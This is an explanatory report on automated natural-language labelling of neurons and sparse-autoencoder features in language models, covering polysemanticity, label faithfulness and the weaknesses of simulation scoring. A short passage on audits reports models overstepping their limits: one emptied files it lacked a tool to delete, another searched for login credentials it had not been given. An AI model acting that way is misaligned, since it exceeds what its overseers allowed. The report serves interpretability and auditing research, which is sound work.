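# Plausible but unfaithful natural-language labels for neurons and learned features

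## Neurons, learned features and what a label claims about them

In research on the inner workings of language models, a label is a short plain-language description of what one component of a model responds to, such as "years between 2000 and 2003" or "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers also call labels explanations, descriptions or interpretations. Since 2023, they have used language models to write labels in bulk, because a single model can have hundreds of thousands or even millions of components. People use the labels to find components of interest and to audit or change a model's behaviour. Many labels sound right but fail when researchers test them on new sentences.

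### Neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's numbers separately. The MLP multiplies the numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and multiplies by another matrix to return the list to its original size. A neuron is one position in the list that the nonlinear function produces. The neuron's activation on a token is the number at that position, and the neuron is usually said to fire when that number is above zero. The version of GPT-2 for which OpenAI published labels in 2023 has 307,200 neurons.

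Most neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Any short phrase that covered everything either neuron responds to would be so general that it would also cover many other things.

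One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This would work as long as few concepts are present at once, because they would then seldom interfere with one another.

Superposition may not fully explain polysemantic neurons, because training can favour them even without it. Bricken and colleagues show this with a toy calculation. Their model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and receives four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln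 2, or about 0.7. Training will tend to produce the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower.

### Sparse autoencoders and their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its job is to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

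Here *x* is the model's activation vector at one token. The encoder (the right-hand formula) computes a number *f<sub>i</sub>* for every item on the list, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder (on the left) multiplies each number by that item's fixed direction *d<sub>i</sub>* and adds up the results. Training sets the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* and the constants *b* and *c<sub>i</sub>*. It rewards a close reconstruction of *x* and penalises large totals of *f<sub>i</sub>*, so most of the numbers end up at zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and instead keep the *k* largest values, setting the rest to zero.

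Each item on the list is a feature, and *f<sub>i</sub>(x)* is its activation. The whole list is often called a dictionary. Only a small fraction of a dictionary's features are active on any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) set out to label autoencoders for which the number was under 60.

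A feature can reveal a pattern that is spread across many neurons. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on text in Arabic script. When they searched the same model for neurons with Arabic script among their 20 strongest examples, they found one neuron, with one such example. The feature's direction draws on at least 27 neurons to a noticeable degree, so anyone inspecting neurons one at a time would have missed it.

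Rewriting a model's activations as learned features loses some information. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activations. GPT-4's predictions became only as good as would be expected from a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Even perfect labels for every feature would therefore leave out the information that the features miss.

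Neurons remain useful units of analysis alongside learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that lets a Llama model match verbs to subjects ("The parents are", not "is") while every other component stays fixed at its average value. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, which makes neurons comparable to SAE features on this test. Arora and colleagues attribute earlier, less favorable results for neurons partly to measuring in the wrong place, after the MLP's second matrix, where the sets are about 100 times larger. The test measures how few neurons a task needs, and a neuron that matters to a task can still be hard to describe. Still, the result is a good reason to consider both neurons and features, and this report uses "unit" for either one.

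### Why researchers want labels

Training a dictionary produces a few million directions but doesn't identify which ones concern bridges or legal citations. There are too many for people to read examples of each, and OpenAI gave the same reason for having GPT-4 write labels for the neurons of GPT-2.

Once features have labels, people use the labels to find them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released autoencoders for its entire Gemma 3 family of open models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The website Neuronpedia hosts the autoencoders, and its *Gemma-3-27B* page has a box for searching the labels (which the site calls explanations) and a link to a steering tool. Someone looking for a deception feature may search for "deception", pick a result and start experimenting without ever checking how the feature behaves on ordinary text.

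Developers also use labelled features for audits. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe the usual routine, which is to find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, see which features were active, and investigate the important ones. Even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, so a readable name for each feature saves a lot of work. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports applying the method to samples of training transcripts. It selected features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged transcripts where the activation of one of them was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.

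In one flagged episode, a model was instructed to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing this. Anthropic took that as a sign that the model internally represented the restriction it was ignoring as a moral one, and worried about what training on such an episode might teach. This interpretation depends heavily on the label and the example texts shown beside it. If the feature instead tracks, for example, apologetic phrasing, the worry loses most of its support.

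Steering, the most direct use of a feature, means pushing the model's activations along the feature's direction while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

### Three claims in one label

Take the label "Arabic script". A reader could understand it as any of the following claims, or as all of them together:

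- the unit fires on all text in Arabic script;
- the unit fires only on text in Arabic script;
- the model uses the unit for Arabic script, so that changing the unit's activation changes what the model does with such text.

These claims can differ in accuracy, even for the tidy features that researchers choose as showcases. Bricken and colleagues found that 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires are in Arabic script, although such tokens make up only 0.13% of the data. The claim that it fires only on Arabic script is therefore roughly right. The claim that it fires on all Arabic script is weaker, because a different feature fires on the common prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", and this one doesn't. The claim about use is well supported. In the example they display, ablating the feature (removing its activation) made the model worse at predicting the Arabic tokens.

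Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe a similar split on a smaller scale. One of their features fires almost exclusively on apostrophes, but not on all of them, since other features cover the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". Ablating it mainly lowers the probability the model assigns to a following "s". "Apostrophes" is a natural label for this feature, but it covers more text than the feature fires on.

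Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, make the claims about firing testable by treating a label as a set of strings. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003" and every other way of referring to those years. The label then claims that the neuron fires on all and only the strings in the set. Since the set is infinite, a tester can only check a finite sample of it. The tester also has to decide what the label means, since English does not settle whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003.

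Their separate test for use rests on a distinction between information a model encodes and information it uses. A neuron's activation may track a concept even though nothing later in the model depends on the neuron. A neuron may also serve a purpose that its activations do not reveal. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both functions.

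Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model output words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a transcript in which a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Strengthening the feature strongly suppressed the search rather than encouraging it, often because the model stopped and refused on safety grounds. In some other settings, Anthropic found that moderate strengthening of such features did increase the bad behaviour, and that refusals took over only at higher strengths. The label may fairly describe when the feature fires, but it is a poor guide to the effect of strengthening it.

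Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reasons. An interpretation can be either without being the other. A label is plausible if someone who sees it next to a handful of activating examples (texts on which the unit fires) finds it convincing. It is faithful if its claims are true. A label can be faithful to a unit's activations, if the unit fires on all and only the matching text, and to the unit's effects, if interventions change the output as the label would lead one to expect.

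A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous because nothing prompts the reader to check it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the computer reached it. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts when discussing systems that put a model's activations into words. The same paper requires that a check on an explanation be able to refute it. Checking a label against the examples that inspired it does not meet that standard very well.

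### Precision, recall and F1

For the claims about firing, degrees of faithfulness have standard measures. Treat the label as a prediction: the unit will fire on inputs that match the label and stay silent on the rest. Huang and colleagues then define

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matching inputs on which the unit fires}}{\text{all matching inputs}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{matching inputs on which the unit fires}}{\text{all inputs on which the unit fires}}$$

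Low precision means the unit often fails to fire on text the label describes, so the claim about "all" is false. Low recall means the unit also fires on text the label leaves out, so the claim about "only" is false. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. When they differ, F1 is closer to the lower value than to the higher one, so a high F1 requires both to be high.

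Suppose a feature fires on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". In a corpus with 1,000 uses of "stop", 60 follow "don't" and 40 follow "won't", so the feature fires 100 times. This constructed example builds on a feature that Gao and colleagues report, which fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and on a variant that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used in 2024 to explain labels that are too broad or too narrow.

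| Label | Matching uses of "stop" | Feature fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| "stop after don't" | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| "stop after don't or won't" | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The invented numbers matter less than how plausible the top two labels would look to a reader. "The word stop" fits every activating example, but the feature activates on only one in ten uses of the word. "Stop after don't" fails only on the "won't" cases, and a reader whose few examples all contain "don't" would have no reason to object. To catch the error in the broad label, a reader would need to see uses of "stop" that don't activate the feature, and a display of activating examples contains none.

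Papers use different terms for these measures, which can cause confusion. Bricken and colleagues use specificity (when the feature is on, the concept is usually present) and sensitivity (when the concept is present, the feature is usually on). Their specificity is recall as defined above, and their sensitivity is precision, because they measure how well the feature detects the concept, whereas precision and recall here measure how well the label predicts the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use "sensitivity" for how reliably a feature fires on new text that resembles its activating examples, a related measure that needs no label.

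Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity. Templeton and colleagues checked specificity by having a language model rate about 1,000 activations for each of a few features, but they had more trouble with sensitivity, which requires a fair sample of text about the concept. Such a sample is difficult to generate without bias. A feature may also stand for something narrower than its label, in which case it will miss much of the text that fits the label. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature fired strongly each time, which is encouraging but covers only one famous landmark.

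Precision and recall also treat every activation as simply active or inactive. Paulo and colleagues defend this for SAE features because these are inactive on nearly all text, so knowing when a feature fires captures most of what there is to predict about it. But the cut-off can matter a good deal. Only 25% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is barely active are in Arabic script, compared with 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. The recall of the label "Arabic script" could therefore be mediocre or excellent, depending on how strong an activation must be to count as firing.

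## How a language model writes a label

Researchers first automated labelling in networks that process images. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used a collection of images in which people had marked, pixel by pixel, where each of about 1,200 concepts appeared, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit, the researchers took the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and measured their overlap with the regions marked for each concept. The concept with the greatest overlap became the label. This method can only choose from its list, and its choice can differ from what a person would write. For example, it labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

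MILAN, a method introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes open-ended phrases instead. It represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted. Its creators asked people to describe what such sets of regions had in common, for about 20,000 neurons, and trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new neuron with image set *E*, MILAN searches for the description *d* that maximises

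$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Here *p(d | E)* is the estimated probability that a person would describe those images with *d*, and *p(d)* is the probability that a person would use *d* regardless of the neuron. Subtracting λ log *p(d)*, with λ set to 0.2, penalises generic phrases. Even so, some labels were vague ("similar color patterns") and others were wrong. MILAN labelled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its label for a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

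In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to text in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 label every neuron of GPT-2 XL, 6,400 in each of 48 layers. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) reused the procedure and describe it in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2's training data, each 64 tokens long, through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 only the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens with the activation beside each one. GPT-4 replied with a short description.

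OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly when GPT-4 used them to predict activations. Leo Gao, a member of the team, was the first to notice that the labels were too broad.

### From activations to a phrase

Labelling still follows the same steps, though the settings vary. Paulo and colleagues, whose software is open source, label the features of a sparse autoencoder as follows:

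1. They run the model on 10 million tokens from a public training corpus, in stretches of 256 tokens.
2. They record the activation of every feature on every token.
3. For each feature, they choose 40 activating examples, each 32 tokens long.
4. They put double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fires and list the activation strengths after each example.
5. They give the examples to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, which returns one short description.

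Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

The prompt contains a few demonstrations of the task before the real examples. In one of them, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the model answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The examples don't justify "positive sentiment", because a feature that fires on every idiom, including negative ones such as "kick the bucket", could have produced the same three. A longer version of the demonstration includes the reasoning, which adds "positive sentiment" at the end because all three texts share it. An explainer that copies this reasoning will treat anything its examples have in common as part of the label.

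The format of the examples seems to matter less for more capable explainers. Lee and colleagues replaced the original list of tokens and activations with ordinary text, followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron strongly. Labels from GPT-3.5 improved, while labels from GPT-4 scored about the same.

Their study also measured how convincing labels look to people. Five of the authors rated labels from 1 to 5 while looking at displays of the neurons' activations. The neurons came from a pool whose published labels had scored relatively well. GPT-4's labels, written from the original format, averaged 4.4. But when GPT-3.5 used labels of this kind to predict activations on new text, for neurons from the same pool, its predictions had a correlation of 0.23 with the real activations. That is low for labels rated so highly, though a stronger model might have done better.

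### Strong and weak activations

Most researchers have shown the explainer only the examples that activate the unit most strongly, where a pattern is usually clearest. *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists several methods that do this, and in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) the explainer gets the ten strongest examples. Bills and colleagues found that strongly activating examples led to better labels than random ones, according to Atkinson and Feucht's university course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024).

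But the text that activates a unit weakly can differ in kind from the text that activates it strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. They also ablated each neuron in the classifier separately and measured how much the classifier's predictions changed on each image. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most, the only ones MILAN would use, accounted for 0.26% of the neuron's total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for only 31%.

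The figures for SAE features are probably less extreme. A feature is at zero on most text, so ablating it has an effect only on the small share where it fires. Weak activations can still mislead. The Arabic-script feature, for example, often fires weakly on text in other scripts.

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the 40 examples for more than 500 features. A scorer then used each label to judge text on which the feature did or didn't fire. The table gives the median accuracy on two versions of this task. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

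| Examples given to the explainer | Fuzzing (marked tokens) | Detection (whole passages) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random, from all activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Spread evenly over levels of activation | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Labels written from the strongest examples were concise and specific. They were better at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature, but they missed more of the text that activates it weakly. The differences in the table are small compared with the variation between features, and the test favours labels written from broader samples because it draws equally on every tenth of the activation range. EleutherAI observed of a similar result that labels should score higher when the examples used for writing resemble those used for testing. On a third score, based on how similar the label is to the text, labels written from the strongest examples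 did best.

The choice of examples matters far more for some individual features. For one feature, the explainer was given only the strongest examples and described a buffer, in the sense of something that separates or protects. With examples from the whole range of activations, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and its fuzzing accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.95. The first label described only a concept and missed that the feature responds partly to spelling.

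For another feature, though, the strongest examples produced a better label than random ones. The label based on the strongest examples was about food, eating and leftovers, and its accuracy was 0.89. When given random examples, the explainer wrote about tokens that come before or after prepositions and articles, and that label's accuracy was 0.57, not much better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues warn that sampling evenly by tenths of the activation range can also produce labels that are too broad to be meaningful.

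Some recent papers mix strong and weak examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. *DECODE* (2026) uses five from each quarter and no extra strong ones. Mixed samples should help with a feature like "buffer", as long as the weaker examples don't obscure the pattern in the strong ones.

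### Missing near misses and missing context

More examples and better explainers help only up to a point. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, median detection accuracy rose from 0.71 with 10 examples to 0.74 with 40, and 60 examples brought no further gain. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by a person scored about the same as Llama's, except that the person's labels did somewhat better on simulation. Today's explainers are much stronger and may find patterns that these models overlooked, but no explainer can recover a condition that the examples don't reveal.

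The most important omission is text that doesn't activate the unit. For the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", that means every other use of "stop". Adding random inactive text wouldn't help much, because a random passage probably won't contain "stop" at all, so any label that mentions the word will seem to separate active from inactive text perfectly. The explainer needs near misses, which resemble the activating examples but don't activate the unit. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* collects near misses by looking for text that activates a similar feature but not the one being labeled. However, it uses them only to test finished labels and doesn't show them to the explainer.

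*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) departs from the usual practice by giving the explainer, GPT-4o, 50 samples per feature, half of them inactive. All the samples come from radiology data, so the inactive ones are probably closer to near misses than random web text would be.

The examples also leave out most of the surrounding text. In a model that processes text from left to right, an activation can depend only on the current token and those before it. Paulo and colleagues allow the active token to appear anywhere in the 32-token example, so when that token is near the beginning, nearly everything that could have caused the activation is missing. Suppose a feature fires on the word "court" only in novels. A short excerpt from a courtroom scene may look just like one from a newspaper, and "court" would be a natural but incorrect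 label.

Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to miss features that depend on long stretches of text. To use longer examples, they would have to show fewer of them or pay for a more powerful explainer. Slightly changing the length made little difference to their scores, so 32-token examples may be long enough for most features. They could still be too short for features that respond to the type of document or the course of a conversation.

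### One neuron, three apparent meanings

The choice of corpus can change a label completely. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before anyone used GPT-4 to write labels, by having people look for the patterns. They ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT, an earlier language model. The sentences came from four datasets: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT's final layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for each sentence, and they treated each number as a neuron.

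In the Quora data, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meanings of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Any one of these groups of sentences would support a confident label, but the three labels would have nothing in common.

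To find out how often this happens, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, some contained those that most strongly activated a random direction (an arbitrary weighted combination of neurons), and the rest contained random sentences. The annotators knew which of four sources the sentences came from, but not whether a set was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

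Random directions did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of the sets. There is no particular reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept, so a clear pattern among a unit's strongest examples is weak evidence that the unit represents that pattern. By contrast, Bau and colleagues had found that random directions in an image model matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units. But they compared each unit with a fixed list of concepts, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators could name any pattern they noticed, much as an explainer can.

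This is partly because each source covers a narrow range of language. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's source with high accuracy from BERT's vectors alone. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so if one question about a song ranks near the top for some direction, other questions about songs are likely to rank there too. The results also depended on the annotators, some of whom reported almost three times as many patterns per direction as others.

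Bolukbasi and colleagues found some meanings that hold across sources. They divided each source's sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single source, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It was true in all four sources for only 1.9%, still far more than chance would produce.

These numbers don't carry over directly to today's labels. An SAE feature fires on individual tokens, and researchers train autoencoders partly to get units with fewer unrelated meanings than neurons have. But the explainer still gets the strongest examples from whatever corpus the researchers chose, and that choice affects even which features fire. In one large autoencoder, 15% of the features never fired on Paulo and colleagues' 10 million tokens, compared with 1% on a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training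 data. The labels' median scores were similar for both corpora, but a given feature might still get a different label from each.

The risk of an unfaithful label is greatest when someone reuses the label on a different kind of text from the one it was based on. For example, someone who uses labels based on web text to audit a model's medical conversations assumes that each feature responds to the same thing in both. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* avoids existing labels for this reason and writes new ones from the texts being studied.

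### Labels without a pattern

Some sets of examples have no pattern that a short phrase could capture, but the explainer usually has to write a label anyway. Paulo and colleagues require it to end its answer with a label and forbid it from listing alternatives. The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), however, lets the explainer answer that the pattern is unclear.

Letting a labeler report that it sees no pattern may not be enough to prevent labels based on coincidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators could report this, but at least one of the two still found a pattern in 52% of the random sets. Language models may be just as prone to this, and a label based on a coincidence looks no different from any other.

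Generating several labels for the same feature can expose some unfaithful labels. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* draws five random sets of ten from a feature's 100 strongest examples and has the explainer label each set separately. *DECODE* collects three independently written labels per feature and scores how closely they agree. If the labels diverge, there may be no stable pattern, or the feature may respond to several things. Agreement is less informative, because explainers given the same examples can all make the same mistake.

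Sometimes the pattern is in the unit's effect rather than in the text that activates it. EleutherAI gave Llama 3 70B examples of text that activates a feature that fires on assorted prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation marks. From the examples alone, the explainer described the activating tokens as "various function words and punctuation marks" and found nothing of interest in the preceding tokens. It produced a label about female pronouns only when the researchers also gave it a list of the words that the feature makes more likely to come next, which were all forms of "she" and "her".

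## How a label is scored by predicting activations

An accurate label should let someone who has never seen a unit's activations predict where it fires. To score labels this way, Bills and colleagues gave each one to GPT-4, which they called the simulator, and had it predict the neuron's activations on text that hadn't been used to write the label. They then compared the predictions with the real activations. Researchers still use this method, known as simulation scoring, and most of the later scores that need less compute are also based on what a label predicts.

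### Simulation scoring

The simulator reads the label and a passage, then predicts an activation for every token. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the predictions run from 0, for no activation, to 10, for a very strong one. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real values:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

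Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is the real activation on token *t*, *â<sub>t</sub>* is the predicted one, and the bars mark averages. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, notes that OpenAI's code pools the tokens of all test passages and computes a single correlation.

A score of 1 means that the predictions have a perfect positive linear relationship with the real activations, and a score of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the score unchanged, so the simulator has to predict where the unit fires more or less strongly, but not the scale of its activations. Because the formula squares each token's distance from the average, a few strong activations can outweigh many weak ones, and a label that describes only the strong ones may still score well.

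The square of the score is the share of the variation in the real activations that the predictions account for when rescaled to fit as well as possible. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variation, and a score of 0.15 to about 2%.

The score also depends on the simulator. Paulo and colleagues got higher simulation scores on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with Llama 3.1 70B. A low score can mean that the label is wrong or that the simulator failed to apply a good label. The original procedure averages the possible activation values, weighted by the probability that the simulator gives to each, so it requires access to those probabilities. OpenAI's public interface didn't provide them for GPT-4 in 2023, so Cunningham and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both used versions of GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

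### Five strong passages and five random ones

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually test each label on only a few passages. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the two test sets that Bills and colleagues used. The first has five random passages. The second, called top-and-random, adds five of the passages that activate the unit most strongly, and became the standard choice.

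Most units seldom fire, so the test set includes passages with strong activations. If a feature fires in one passage out of every thousand, five random passages will contain no activation 99.5% of the time. The real activations will then all be zero, and the correlation will be undefined because its formula divides by zero. Adding these passages guarantees some activation to predict, but the test set no longer resembles ordinary text.

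According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues had a second reason for building the test around the strongest activations. Such a test shows how well the method might work if each unit had only one meaning.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the procedure to SAE features. They cut a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and rescaled each feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They skipped any feature whose activation varied in fewer than 20 fragments. GPT-4 wrote each label from five of the 20 fragments that activated the feature most strongly. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all.

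They also required the activation to vary within each random fragment, so the feature had to fire somewhere in it. This avoids running simulations on fragments where the feature never fires, but those fragments are the most likely to show that a label is too broad.

Among the first five features in one of their dictionaries, the label "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and a label about the letter "W" and words that begin with it scored 0.55. The label "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means its predictions tended slightly in the wrong direction. The label about legal terms sounds at least as sensible as the one about "W", and a reader couldn't tell from its wording that it predicts activations much less well.

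Scores were much lower when Cunningham and colleagues tested on random fragments alone, as they had been for Bills and colleagues. Part of the drop is probably because the mixed test is easy, since activations are usually large in the strongly activating fragments and small in the random ones. But a small random sample tends to underestimate the true correlation, because it usually misses the rare, strong activations. SAE features scored higher than neurons and other alternatives on both tests, especially in the early layers, so the comparison between kinds of unit is more trustworthy than the level of any one score.

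### What the scores showed for GPT-2

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. The typical score was far lower, averaging 0.16 among 400 neurons that Chen sampled from OpenAI's published results. The average was 0.147 in layer 10, which Bills and colleagues used for comparisons. Lee and colleagues relabelled a random sample of GPT-2 XL's neurons with GPT-4 and got an average of 0.12 using their weaker simulator.

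Scores fell in deeper layers and dropped sharply for larger models, probably partly because of the neurons themselves. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment in which Bills and colleagues held a label's predictions fixed and adjusted a direction in layer 10 until its activations matched them better, then wrote a new label and repeated both steps. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. This shows that the explainer and simulator can produce high scores for suitable units, but it can't show that GPT-2 uses these directions, because the procedure searches for ones that are easy to describe.

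OpenAI says that, according to GPT-4, a label scoring 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". This is narrower than saying that the label describes the neuron, because it leaves out weaker activations. Most of the neurons with such labels were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to understand many interesting neurons.

Bills and colleagues also considered whether high-scoring labels might work as a kind of code that helps GPT-4 predict activations but means little to people. They asked people to compare labels, and people preferred the ones that scored well. This is some evidence against the labels being a code, but false labels can also appeal to people, so the preference is better evidence that the score tracks plausibility than that it tracks faithfulness.

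OpenAI listed several limits of the method itself:

- A neuron's behaviour may be too complex for a short label, or may correspond to a concept for which people have no word.
- The labels describe the text that activates a neuron and leave out what the neuron does to the model's output. Bills and colleagues did devise a score based on intervention, but mostly used correlation as a cheaper substitute.
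- The method doesn't explain what causes the neuron to fire. A label only describes a correlation, so even a high-scoring one could do very badly on text unlike the text used to test it.
- The whole procedure takes a lot of computing power.

### How a label that is too broad can score 1.0

High-scoring labels can fail even on ordinary text. Take the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and test the label "the word stop" on ten passages of 64 tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that:

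- the feature's activation is 10 when it fires and 0 otherwise;
- the simulator applies the label perfectly, predicting 10 on every "stop" and 0 on everything else;
- each of the five strong passages contains one "stop", and the feature fires on it;
- none of the five random passages contains "stop".

The predictions then match the real activations on all 640 tokens, so the label scores 1.0. Going by the invented counts used earlier for this feature, the label would be wrong nine times out of ten on ordinary text.

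The too-narrow label "stop after don't" scores lower on this test. If three of the five strong passages contain "don't" and two contain "won't", the simulator misses the two "won't" activations, and the label scores 0.77. The table compares these scores with F1 and with the correlation on a large, fair sample of text. For a binary unit that is rarely on, that correlation is approximately the square root of the product of precision and recall.

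| Label | F1 | Score on the ten passages | Correlation on a fair sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| "stop after don't" | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| "stop after don't or won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column shows that correlation would penalise the broad label heavily given enough ordinary text, so the problem is the choice of passages, not the use of correlation. The ten passages reverse the order of the first two labels because they include every kind of text on which the feature fires and none of the text on which it might have fired but didn't.

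Even a counterexample in the test set may not lower a label's score much. If one of the random passages contained an ordinary "stop", the broad label's score would fall only to 0.91. It would take three such passages to bring it below 0.8.

Real simulators make mistakes and real activations vary, so a perfect score is unlikely. But Gao and colleagues report that the label covering every "stop" scored highly for the feature on which this example is based. They conclude that simulation scores depend disproportionately on recall, and EleutherAI agrees. The standard test set seldom includes weaker activations, so it mostly measures recall for the strongest ones.

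Huang and colleagues give a general form of the argument. Their example is a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Let *n* be the share of passages in the corpus that contain "2001". The probability that at least one of the five random passages contains it is

$$1 - (1 - n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If *n* is 0.1%, the random passages contradict the label in about 0.5% of tests. In the other 99.5%, the label can score perfectly, even though its precision is 0.5 on a test set in which half of the matching passages contain "2000" and half contain "2001". The test needs strong passages because they rarely turn up in a random sample, and counterexamples rarely turn up there either.

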